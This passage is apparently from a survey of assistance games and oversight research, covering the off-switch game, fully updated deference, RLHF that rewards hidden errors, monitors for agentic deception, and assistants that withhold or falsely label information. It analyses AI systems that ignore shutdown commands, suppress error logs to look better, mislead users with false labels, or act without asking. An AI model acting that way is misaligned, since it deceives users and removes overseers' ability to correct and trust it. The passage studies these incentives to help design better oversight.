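0.9 × 10p − 0.1 × 40(1 − p) = 13p − 4

and clearing at once is worth 50p − 40. Waiting is best only when p is between 4/13 and 36/37, or about 31% and 97.3%. Below that range the robot switches itself off, and above it the robot clears the desk without waiting.

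The upper limit is where "no" stops changing the robot's decision. A robot that is 99% sure would still be 92% sure after hearing "no", and clearing would still be worth 5.8 by its own calculation. Letting the owner decide would then only add the owner's mistakes. The robot can reach this point quickly, since two independent pieces of evidence that are each right 90% of the time can raise its confidence from 70% to 99.5%.

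People may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but this barely changes the limit, because most of what the robot loses by waiting comes from wrong refusals. If the owner refuses a wanted clearing 10% of the time and almost never allows an unwanted one, the robot still stops waiting at about 97.6%.

Critics call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that an agent unsure of its goal would prefer to learn the goal by observing people, after which it would have no reason to defer to them. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's response to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which developed these games. The Berkeley researchers had already noted a version of the problem. In the off-switch game, the person's decision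 is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had another source, it might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

One reply is that a well-informed robot sometimes shouldn't defer. In an example from *The Off-Switch Game*, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. If the robot's 99% estimate is accurate, clearing the desk at once is better on average (9.5) than waiting (8.87).

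But people want an off switch mainly for cases where the robot is wrong. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that its owner wants the desk cleared, in situations where owners want this only 70% of the time. It then clears the desk at once and loses 5 on average, when waiting would have earned 5.1. The robot can't detect the mistake from its own calculation, which uses the 99%.

A correct robot may never become certain, because behaviour often fits more than one reward function. But the remaining uncertainty is a reason to wait only if the person's decision would reveal something new. Designers also can't solve the problem simply by making the robot less sure. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues exaggerated the robot's uncertainty in simulations, it waited more readily but was less useful, especially when it had many possible actions.

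The strongest evidence against relying on uncertainty alone comes from *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), which shows that a robot may ignore a shutdown command if its programmers make an error in the reward function or the prior. For example, a sign error could make the desk robot calculate a reward of 40 for clearing a desk whose owner wants it left alone. When the owner says "no", the robot correctly learns what the owner wants, and its expected reward for clearing the desk rises. Checking whether the model predicts people's behaviour can catch some errors, but it would miss this one because the robot still predicts its owner's behaviour well.

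*Human Control* (2023) lists conditions that together guarantee the robot shuts down when it should. The robot must know from its observations what the person values, and it must be able to control whether it shuts down. The person must never request a shutdown when continuing would be better. Apart from the person's values, the robot must observe everything the person observes. A person who errs 10% of the time breaks one of these conditions.

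*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the shutdown problem relative to particular circumstances, because the desirable response to a shutdown request may depend on the situation. A designer could make a robot obey an adult's request whatever it believes about the reward, and accept the loss when the adult is wrong. Uncertainty about the reward can give a robot an incentive to accept oversight in many situations, but it can't replace a switch that still works when the robot's beliefs are wrong.

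### A building assistant

Most early experiments with assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer. In the Minecraft-like game that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, the goal is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, built in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells. The player sees the house plan, but the assistant doesn't. Each time either of them places or removes a block, they gain 1 point if the change is correct and lose 1 if it isn't.

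The researchers first tried PPO, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error. It could build a house when it knew the plan, but was almost no help when it didn't. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The reward also depended on what the player did, so it was hard to tell which of the assistant's actions had helped.

Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly. But the two players no longer shared a reward, and Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant could gain by stopping the other player from building.

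Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the goal separately from learning how to act. It uses a recurrent neural network with four outputs:

- Which action the assistant should take.
- The expected return.
- The probability of each type of block in each cell of the plan.
- The player's next action.

A tree search similar to POMCP uses the last two outputs to simulate what might happen next. After each batch of games, the network learns to match the actions the search preferred, the returns that followed, the true plans and the player's real actions. The training program can supply the plans because it chose them.

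Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants with a simulated player on 1,000 new houses.

| Assistant | House completed | Player's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Removing the search after training did not change the results. The search had helped the network learn, and the network could then choose actions on its own.

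### Which human model?

An assistant that trains with a simulated player may fail with real players, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human players. The two that had learned to maximise reward predicted people's actions poorly. They also built almost the whole house within ten minutes, while real people built 80% of it in that time.

Three other models learned to imitate people from recordings of 18 games with five players. They predicted actions well, but the best built only 41% of the house in ten minutes, probably because small errors accumulated. The last three combined imitation with tree search, a method called *piKL*. The version trained on all the recordings built 75% and still predicted people's actions fairly well. Assistants trained with piKL models tended to do best when paired with other simulated players.

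Real people then tested AssistanceZero, an assistant trained with this piKL model. Each participant built the same house once for practice, then four more times in random order, once alone and once with each of three assistants. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human expert and 4.0 for the human expert.

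With AssistanceZero, participants needed significantly fewer building actions than when they worked alone. They also liked how it responded to corrections. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the other wrong ones itself.

These results show that an agent can help real people without knowing exactly what they want, even with a vast number of possible goals. They are weaker evidence about how assistance games compare with other training methods. The imitating assistant first trained on 10,000 simulated games but had recordings of only nine games in which the expert played the assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't test full RLHF, arguing that people would find it hard to judge single moves in this game, such as a step to the left.

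### Could this replace RLHF?

Applying assistance games to language models is still mainly a proposal. Laidlaw and colleagues discussed it only as future work, and a year later *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* still described RLHF as a conventional method.

One reason to change RLHF is that it rewards answers people approve of, and people can approve of a bad answer if it misleads them. Another is that RLHF usually compares single replies, so a model has little reason to ask a question now to give a better answer later.

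In the version Laidlaw and colleagues outline, each message is an action and θ is a written description of a task. One language model plays a user who knows the task, and the assistant has to work it out during the conversation. Another language model sees the description and judges at the end whether the assistant completed the task. For programming, hidden tests could replace the judge, so the assistant would gain by fixing bugs the user hadn't noticed.

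This design should reduce the incentive to mislead the user, because the user's approval no longer determines the reward. But it needs a simulated user who asks, answers and makes mistakes as real people do. An assistant could also learn to exploit errors in the judge, or bugs that the hidden tests miss.

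## What goes wrong when the person also sees only part of the situation?

In the assistance games described so far, the person knew the goal and could see the state. But an owner who comes home to a clear living-room floor can't tell whether the robot put the toys in their box or pushed them under the sofa. If the owner praises the robot either way, the robot has no reason to use the box.

### How training rewards appearances

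Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse RLHF when the agent sees the full state but the person who compares its runs does not. Let s be a whole run, O(s) what the person sees of it, and B(s′ | O(s)) the probability that the person then gives to run s′. The person's estimate of the return is

G_obs(s) = Σₛ′ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′)

where G is the true return. Suppose toys in the box are worth 10 and toys under the sofa 2, and an owner who sees a clear floor is 90% sure that the toys are in the box. A clear floor then looks worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, wherever the toys are.

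The person compares runs in the usual Boltzmann-rational way, but with G_obs in place of G. Standard RLHF treats these comparisons as evidence about G. Lang and colleagues prove that if each run always produces the same observations, RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns G_obs, up to an added constant. It then selects the policy that maximizes average G_obs (written J_obs) instead of average G (written J).

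This would be harmless if the person knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, because the estimates would then be right on average. An owner who knew that the robot always used the sofa would value every clear floor at 2. But real judges rarely know the policy, which keeps changing during training.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

For a single run, the overestimation error is E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G) and the underestimation error is E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs). Lang and colleagues average both errors over a policy's runs and compare the policy with a truly optimal one, π*.

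- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average E⁺ than π* and a higher J_obs.
- A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average E⁻ than π* and a lower J.

Overjustification means giving up real value to make good work visible. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting going through last week's work, so the adviser is well informed but there is no time left to plan the next step. Neither definition requires the agent to have any intention.

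Their main theorem is that a policy that is optimal under J_obs but not under J must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, as long as π* is not also optimal under J_obs. The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, J_obs − J equals the average E⁺ minus the average E⁻. The trained policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than π*, so its difference is larger. It must therefore have more overestimation or less underestimation than π*. More overestimation together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with the lower J is overjustification.

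### Hidden errors and long logs

In Lang and colleagues' first example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. The judge sees only a log. The agent's total reward is 1 for installing the drivers alone and 11 for installing both. If the CUDA installation fails, the total is −4, or −5 if the agent also suppressed the error message.

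When the log shows the drivers but has no entry for CUDA, the agent may have stopped after the drivers or hidden a failure. A judge who thinks these equally likely values the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. The table shows each policy's true average return and how good it looks to the judge, first in this case and then in one where the judge is more suspicious and the installation is harder.

| Policy | 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion: true | Looks | 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion: true | Looks |
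|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and suppress errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

With the easier installation, RLHF selects the agent that suppresses errors, a case of deceptive inflation. To prevent this, the judge would have to believe there is more than an 83% chance that a silent log hides errors.

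Making the person more suspicious doesn't help with the harder installation. The agent should stop after the drivers, but its log then looks as if the agent had hidden a failure. RLHF therefore selects an agent that attempts the installation, which will probably fail, and logs the failure to show that it hid nothing. This behavior is called overjustification. Lang and colleagues show that when the installation's chance of success is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion makes RLHF select the right policy.

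In the second example, the agent has installed the programming language Python and can try to add NumPy, a library for numerical work. Half of all attempts succeed. The installer normally logs only errors, so in the log a success looks the same as never having tried. A "verbose" setting makes a success visible but fills the log with text that the judge dislikes. Compared with having Python alone, a quiet success is worth 5, a verbose success 4 and a failure −1.

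| Policy | True return | Looks to a judge who is 90% sure that silence means success | Looks to one who is 10% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't try | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install quietly | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install verbosely | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The judge who trusts silence trains an agent that does nothing and gets credit for it, while the sceptical judge trains one that writes long logs. Installing quietly is the best policy, but it never looks best to the judge, whatever the judge believes about silence.

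Lang and colleagues trained agents with a simulated judge across a range of beliefs and penalties. The agents' behaviour changed exactly where the theory predicted in the CUDA example, and it matched the theory in all but four cases in the NumPy example.

Real human evaluators have also made such mistakes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. They sometimes rewarded the hand for staying in front of the ball, which looked like a grasp on camera. Wen and others reported in 2024 that language models had misled people with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs.

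### Correcting for what the judge believed

A training system could correct for the judge's beliefs if it were given them. In the NumPy example, the judge's comparisons of unambiguous logs show how much worse a failure is than not trying, and the system can use that to calculate the value of Python alone. The trusting judge values a silent log 4.5 more than Python alone. Since this judge thinks there is a 90% chance that NumPy is there, the system can calculate that NumPy is worth 4.5/0.9 = 5. The same calculation for the sceptical judge gives 0.5/0.1 = 5.

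The same correction fails in the CUDA example. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have suppressed an error. Suppose the judge thinks both cases are equally likely. Then adding 100 to the value of success with suppression and subtracting 100 from the value of success without it changes none of the judge's answers. A system could therefore learn these altered values from the answers and train an agent to suppress errors.

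In general, the answers can't rule out adding a function G′ to the true return if G′ comes from some reward function and

Σₛ B(s | o) G′(s) = 0 for every observation sequence o

Lang and colleagues call the set of such functions the *ambiguity*. If it contains only the zero function, the answers determine the return up to a constant, and small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the return. If it contains other functions, a system that accounts for the judge's beliefs can end up with a worse policy than one that ignores them.

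Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four settings of their two examples. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it in three settings. The researchers attributed one of these successes to luck, because the answers in that setting left the return ambiguous. The tests also favored the correction, since the system knew the simulated judge's beliefs and the exact probability of every answer.

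Nobody can write down a real person's probabilities for every possible run of a complex system. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the floor is clear and whether the cupboard is tidy. The judge's ratings determine the return if some weighted sum of the judge's beliefs gives the true features of each possible run.

Suppose an owner who sees a clear floor always believes the cupboard is 80% tidy, and rates the room at 9. This rating could be mostly for the floor or mostly for the cupboard. If the owner also rates a tidy cupboard in a messy room at 5, the floor must be worth 9 − 0.8 × 5 = 5. A system can therefore learn how much the owner values each from a well-chosen extra photograph, without showing the owner everything. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to represent people's beliefs, but they haven't tested this.

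### Could the agent or another model fill the gap?

A judge could also ask the agent what happened, but training may reward answers that the judge believes rather than true ones. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if the judge's feedback during training contains mistakes with a learnable pattern, every "robustly capable" agent gives the answers that the judge would give, including the wrong ones.

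In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead train a second language model as a monitor. It reads the agent's whole record and writes a critique, which a separate verifier checks against the record. When the verifier confirms a deception, the monitor gains reward and the agent loses some.

The penalty has to outweigh what the agent gains by misleading the judge. In the easier CUDA example, suppressing errors looks better than logging them by an average of 1. The agent hides an error in half its runs, so each hidden error needs a penalty of more than 2. The verifier can make mistakes as long as they are too small to make a false critique score higher than a correct one.

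Li and colleagues tested this method on agents built from small language models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In role-playing tasks, it beat the strongest rival methods by 26.0% at reducing deception. In tests of web search and simulated shopping, it beat them by 15.3% and 39.8%, respectively, at completing tasks without deception. The gains persisted when the monitor was a weaker model than the agent. But the monitor needs a complete record to read, so the method helps only when everything was recorded and people lack the time to check it all.

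A person with a complete record can still misjudge what will happen next. *RLHS* (2025) treats this as a separate problem. For example, someone can read all of an assistant's advice, rate it highly, and regret following it a week later.

### Two players who each see something different

People judge the assistant, and they also act alongside it based on what they see. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies assistance games in which the person and the assistant each receive private observations.

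Finding the best pair of policies for such a game is *NEXP-hard*. NEXP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in exponential time, even if the solution is exponentially long. NEXP-hard problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, which has not been proved for PSPACE-complete problems.

When both players see the state, they can plan with one shared belief about the reward parameter θ. Private observations make planning harder because each player also has to consider what the other may have seen and how the other will act on it. If the two could tell each other everything relevant, the game would turn back into an ordinary POMDP. The algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues are efficient because each round of their game has only one move and one reply.

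### Why a helpful assistant might hide something

Emmons and colleagues say that an action *interferes with observations* if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the person more information. One observation gives more information than another if someone could produce the second from the first by discarding or scrambling parts of it.

An assistant with the same goals as the person often has no reason to interfere with what the person sees. Suppose logging is off, and a CUDA installation succeeds half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so the person shouldn't. With a log, the person runs it only after a successful installation, for an average of 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on. In a similar task,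 RLHF selected an agent that hid its errors, because RLHF rewards how the outcome looks to the person, while this assistant's reward depends on what happens.

Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant observes nothing that the person doesn't, some optimal pair of policies involves no interference. But when the assistant knows more than the person, interference can be the best policy. Suppose a person lists the four available versions of CUDA and installs one. Only one version works with the other software on the machine, and only the assistant knows which. If the assistant can't send a message, its best policy is to remove the other three from the list. The person then succeeds every time, instead of one time in four.

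The person does better with the shortened list, even though the full list contains everything in it, because the assistant's choice of what to remove depends on what it knows. A person who knows the assistant's policy can infer that the remaining version works, which the full list doesn't show. Without knowing the policy, they would know only that three versions are missing, and would have lost information. The result therefore doesn't contradict the rule that information never hurts an ideal decision-maker.

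Emmons and colleagues therefore define interference for whole policies as well as for single actions. They prove that every game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy, taken as a whole, does not interfere. The proof relies on the fact that if the assistant switches to a more informative policy, the person can always ignore the extra information and do as well as before. The old rule extends to two cooperating players if both choose their policies well.

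### Hiding things to learn what the person wants

The person's policy in an optimal pair can be unrealistic. Suppose a person chooses between two computers for a job, one with an AMD processor and one with an Intel processor. The person cares a little about the brand but much more about whether a computer is built around graphics chips. The assistant doesn't know either preference and will later choose a computer for the person.

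Both computers on offer are ordinary, so if they are labeled honestly, the person's choice reveals only which brand they prefer. The assistant could falsely label one as a graphics computer and see which the person picks. Suppose getting the preferred brand is worth 1 now and getting the right type of computer is worth 10 later.

- If the assistant labels both computers honestly, the person gets the preferred brand and the assistant guesses the type, for an average of 1 + 5 = 6.
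- If the assistant uses the false label, the person gets the preferred brand half the time and the right type later, for 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.
- If the assistant asks, the total is 11 minus the penalty for the question.

The person and the assistant could avoid the false label by agreeing on a code, such as "picking the first computer means I want graphics chips". But someone who simply picks the better computer wouldn't follow such a code. For such a person, the assistant's best policy interferes even when we consider the policy as a whole.

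Emmons and colleagues prove that this incentive disappears if both players can send each other messages without penalty. In the example, using the false label is better than asking a question only if asking has a penalty above 0.5. The researchers have in mind assistants that make many decisions and would become a nuisance if they asked about each one. But a person who believed the label would be misled, and might well prefer to be asked.

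### Hiding things to make a choice easier

An assistant may also withhold information because people make mistakes. Suppose one of two settings for a command is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual shows which setting is better and by how much. A summary shows only which is better, so for someone who reads only the summary, the better setting has an expected value of 4.

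A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 picks the better setting 98% of the time after reading the summary, for an average of 3.93. After reading the manual, the same person picks the better setting 99.9% of the time when the settings differ by 7, but only 73% of the time when they differ by 1. The average with the manual is 3.86, so the assistant should offer the summary.

This argument depends heavily on the human model, in which people who have just read which setting is better often choose the other one because the difference is small. A more error-prone person, with β = 0.1, should get the manual, which is worth 2.60, compared with 2.39 for the summary. The assistant would therefore need to know how error-prone the person is to tell whether hiding the details helps. The formula also leaves out the practical reason to prefer a summary, which is that long documents are hard to follow.

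### How much should the assistant hide?

Emmons and colleagues measured the trade-off in a simulated shop with five products. Each product's value is the sum of two numbers between 0 and 1. The person sees only the first number, and the assistant sees the second for some of the products. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, and the person chooses among the rest with varying consistency. The researchers ran 30,000 trials for each setting.

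An assistant with no extra knowledge did best when it hid no products, and the more it knew, the more products it should hide. When it knew the second number for two products and the person chose almost at random, it should hide four products, in effect making the choice itself. People who chose more consistently did better when the assistant hid fewer products.

The extreme cases assume that the assistant knows two of the second numbers. A person who chooses completely at random averages 1.00 from the full list and 1.21 if the assistant leaves only one product. A person who always takes the product with the highest visible number averages 1.33 from the full list, 1.35 if the assistant hides the least promising product, and 1.21 if it hides four.

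Hiding one product therefore helps a consistent person very little, and hiding too many does more harm than hiding one does good. The experiment did not include real shoppers, who might resent the missing products or guess why they were hidden. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future assistants could show when they are withholding something and let people override that choice.

### When asking for permission carries a message

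In the original off-switch game, a robot gains by waiting for its owner's decision because the owner knows better. But the robot may have seen a danger that its owner can't see.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that proposes to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show whether the shelf's bracket is about to give way. The grab is worth 430 on average if the bracket is sound and −840 if it isn't, and the operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the bracket is bad. To the operator, the grab is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so an operator who treats the robot's request for permission as routine will approve it. The robot loses 100 by asking and expects approval, so it takes the item without asking, even though its sensors show that the shelf will collapse.

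If the operator and the robot both understood a request to mean danger, the operator would stop the robot, and they would lose 100 instead of 840. Tong shows that they can reach this understanding over repeated rounds, as the operator learns from past accidents or from the pattern of the robot's requests.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, find that an agent may decide without asking its owner even when asking carries no penalty and the owner is perfectly rational. In one example, an agent has some code for deleting the owner's files. The agent knows whether the code is type A or type B, and the owner knows which of three operating systems the computer runs. All six combinations are equally likely. The table shows the value of running the code, and not running it is worth 0.

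| Operating system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose first that the owner sees only the first digit of the version number. If the agent always waits, the owner should allow the code on 2.0 and refuse it on the other two, for an average of (3 + 3)/6 = 1. If the agent runs type A without asking and waits with type B, the owner should still allow type B only on 2.0. The average is then (1 − 2 + 3 + 3)/6 = 0.83, so the agent should always wait.

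Now let the owner see the full version number.

- If the agent always waits, the owner should refuse on 1.0 and allow the code on 1.1 and 2.0. The average is (−2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 1.17.
- If the agent runs type A without asking and waits with type B, the owner should make the same choices about type B. The average is (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 1.33.

The better-informed owner can now block the −5 case and still allow type B on 1.1. The two players run the code in every case except the worst one, but only if the agent doesn't ask about type A. The extra information raises the best average from 1 to 1.33 and halves how often the agent waits.

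Making the agent less informed can also make it wait less. But Garber and colleagues show that if the owner observes everything relevant that the agent observes, always waiting is one of the best policies, even if neither of them knows the full state.

The agent here has the same payoffs as its owner, so when it acts without asking, it does so for the owner's benefit. An owner who finds that an agent has run code without asking can't tell from that alone whether the agent had the right payoffs.

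In this example, the agent can fix the problem by reporting the type of code before it waits. The owner can then make the right decision in all six cases, for an average of 1.67. But the report has to be complete. Garber and colleagues construct games in which the agent can send only a limited number of different messages, and allowing one more changes its best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting.

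## How well do language-model agents cope with hidden states and unstated goals?

Language-model agents now search the web, write programs and book travel for people. They work from text that rarely contains everything they need to know. They usually have no list of possible states, table of probabilities or written reward function.

### The context window as history

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight to London. The agent can look up flights, but only the user knows whether a low fare matters more than a direct route. The task has all the parts of a POMDP:

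| Part | In the flight task |
|---|---|
| State | Which seats are available, and what the user wants |
| Action | A search, a booking or a message to the user |
| Observation | The output of a search tool, or the user's reply |
| History | Everything so far, stored in the *context window* (the text that the model can read at once) |
| Belief | Usually nothing explicit |
| Reward | How well the booking suits the user |

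Most agents put the whole history into the context window, and the model has to work out the state again at every step. This loses no information as long as the history fits, but much of the history may be irrelevant. In *PABU*, Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to keep a short written record of the request, the current stage of the task, the actions already tried at that stage, the actions available and any observations worth saving.

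Across eight environments, this agent completed 81.0% of its tasks, which was 23.9% better than earlier agents that used the full history and the same training examples. It also needed an average of 9.5 steps instead of 13.0. The record contains no probabilities, so it isn't a belief in the strict sense. It can't express, for example, that the user is 70% likely to prefer the low fare.

### Seeing without updating

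An agent can receive an observation and then act as if it hadn't. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent sees a knife on a table, writes that it still needs to find a knife, and keeps searching.

The researchers collected 100 such cases from trained agents in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. To measure what an agent believed, they added a yes-or-no question to its history, such as "Is the key currently in the box?" They then compared the model's scores ℓ for "yes" and "no" as the next word:

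belief = (ℓ_yes − ℓ_no with the history) − (ℓ_yes − ℓ_no without it)

The subtraction removes any general tendency to answer "yes". If a model favours "yes" by 3 with the history and by 4 without it, the result is −1, which counts as leaning towards "no".

Before acting, the agents had no clear belief about the fact in question. After choosing an action but before seeing its result, they had a strong, wrong expectation. The result moved their belief slightly towards the truth, but on average the belief stayed wrong. Wang and colleagues call this *belief inertia*.

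When the researchers added a description of the true state to the history, the agents formed correct beliefs and succeeded much more often. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents' failure to update their beliefs was the main problem. But the description may have included facts the agents had never observed, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra information.

One remedy for belief inertia has the agent write down what it expects, compare this with what it sees, and then write an updated belief. In three sets of household and science tasks, the method raised DeepSeek V3.2's success rate by 4.3 to 8.0 percentage points when the model otherwise acted without reasoning first, but by only 0.7 to 3.1 points when it already reasoned before each action. Qwen models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters gained up to 31.6 points after training with the method. Belief inertia may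 therefore be much less serious in models that reason well.

### Learning not to ask

Training can also discourage an agent from gathering information. Suppose an agent in the tiger problem ignores the growls and opens a door at random. Listening twice first lowers its average reward from −45 to −47, so a training method that rewards only the final result teaches it not to listen. Once it stops listening, it hears no growls and can't learn to interpret them.

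In one task from *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the language model Qwen2.5-7B reads a short description of a medical case, questions a simulated patient and picks a diagnosis. The model's reward rose during training, but its questions didn't become more informative.

To find out how much the model relied on the patient, the researchers replaced every answer with "Unknown":

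| | Score with real answers | Score with "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.25 | 30.5 |
| After training | 61.0 | 55.5 |

Training raised the score by about 20 points with real answers and by 25 points without them. The model had mostly become better at guessing from the initial description. It also stuck to its first judgement more often.

In a separate test, Zou and colleagues kept the agent's questions the same but used a stronger method to interpret the answers. Informative questions were then much more closely linked to high rewards. The questions had been useful, but the training method could not detect their value because the model used the answers poorly.

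The remedy checks whether the reply to each question revealed anything new and gives informative questions more of the credit for the final result, without changing the final reward. It raised performance by up to 60 points across nine tasks.

Agents may also fail to check how their world works. Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, asked models to move a simulated robot arm to a target. In the harder version, the arm always missed the commanded position by the same distance in the same direction, and nobody told the models. With one existing planning method, success fell from 100% to 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and to 12% for GPT-4o. Prompting the models to run small experiments before planning raised success to 80% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 22% for GPT-4o.

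A few test movements are enough to reveal a constant error, so most of these failures happened because the models didn't check for one. Both models are now old, and the experiment doesn't show whether a current model would need the reminder.

### Knowing the better action and not taking it

An agent may understand its situation and still make a poor decision. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked inside three models as they crossed a 5 × 5 grid with obstacles. The models had 24 steps to reach the goal. They could see only the four neighbouring cells, but earlier observations stayed in the prompt.

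The researchers trained a *linear probe*, a simple formula that extracts information from a model's internal activity, to identify the move with the shortest remaining route. They then compared the probe's result with the model's choice.

| Model | Reached the goal | Probe found the best move but the model didn't choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 58.3% of decisions |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 54.6% | 37.5% |
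| Qwen2.5-32B | 58.1% | 34.2% |

The opposite mismatch, where the model chose well and the probe was wrong, occurred in at most 1.8% of decisions. The models often went back and forth between the same cells, although their internal activity contained enough information to find a better move.

But a probe can find information that the model never uses. The researchers had trained this probe on correct answers, so it may have combined facts that the model hadn't. When they pushed the model's activity in the direction the probe used, the model's choices changed only slightly and inconsistently.

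A different intervention worked better. The researchers learned how the model's activity normally changes when one action becomes better than another, then added that change to its activity. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, this raised the average reward of Qwen2.5-32B from 0.358 to 0.452. Information about which action is better can therefore affect the model's decisions, but this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters.

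The grid task is useful because a program can calculate a reference move for every decision. However, the calculation treats unseen cells as free and assigns no value to learning what they contain. It can show that going in circles is a mistake, but the moves it produces aren't the best policy for a POMDP.

### When the user changes the goal

The reward parameter θ never changed in the earlier examples where it was part of the hidden state, but users do change their minds. Someone may ask for a restaurant in New York, add that they are vegan, switch to Brooklyn and then ask the agent to book a table. An agent that treated all this as evidence about one fixed wish would see New York and Brooklyn as a contradiction.

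*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) turned existing test problems into conversations of this kind. The simulated user adds a detail twice, changes one twice and moves on to a related task twice. The final request is always the original problem, so the original answer key still applies. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the model gets the whole problem at once, followed by the percentage after the conversation.

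| Task | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 98 → 82 | 99 → 83 | 99 → 80.5 |
| Database queries | 72 → 66 | 77 → 61 | 80 → 71 |
| Search | 49 → 34 | 53 → 50 | 65 → 57 |
| Fixing software | 72 → 0 | 80 → 62 | 86 → 80 |

The newest of these models lost at least as much in mathematics as the older ones, so this weakness didn't simply fade as models improved. The software results are less reliable because they come from only 50 problems. GPT-5.5's drop from 86% to 80% amounts to three problems.

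GPT-5.1 scored zero mostly because it used up its limit of 100 tool calls per turn while searching through files. DeepSeek V3.2 lost nothing on the same task, but Tack and colleagues had raised its limit to 200 because it often reached 100.

Scores fell most when the user switched to a new task. In mathematics, GPT-5.5 scored 96% when the user only added details, 97% when the user only changed them, and 87.5% when the user only switched tasks. After two switches, GPT-5.1 correctly stated what the user currently wanted only 82% of the time.

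A model can also be given the current request and still answer wrongly. On database queries with task switches, GPT-5.5 scored 65%, compared with 80% when it got the whole problem at once. Repeating the user's exact current request at every turn raised the score from 65% to 75%. If this difference is reliable, about two-thirds of the loss came from losing track of the request and the rest from something else, perhaps distraction by the earlier conversation.

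### Deciding whether to ask

An agent that is unsure what the user wants can ask, but every question takes up the user's time. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use the expected gain from an answer to decide. Their method needs no extra training and works as follows:

1. List the things the user might want, and have the language model give each one a probability b(θ).
2. Calculate the expected value of the best action now, V(b) = maxₐ Σ_θ b(θ) U(θ, a), where U(θ, a) is the value of action a to a user who wants θ.
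3. Take a possible question with a fixed set of answers, and have the model predict how a user with each θ would answer.
4. For each answer y, add the question and answer to the history and have the model estimate new probabilities b_y. Calculate the value of the best action again.
5. Average these values over the possible answers, then subtract V(b) and the penalty c for asking:

net gain = Σ_y Pr(y) V(b_y) − V(b) − c

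6. Ask the question with the highest net gain if that gain is positive, and repeat. Otherwise, act.

Suppose an agent is 97% sure that its user wants the cheapest flight. The right booking is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking the user carries a penalty of 0.05. A conclusive answer would raise the expected value by 0.03, less than the penalty, so the agent should book without asking. If the right booking were worth 10, the answer would add 0.3, so the agent should ask. An agent that asks only when its confidence is below 90% would book without asking in both cases.

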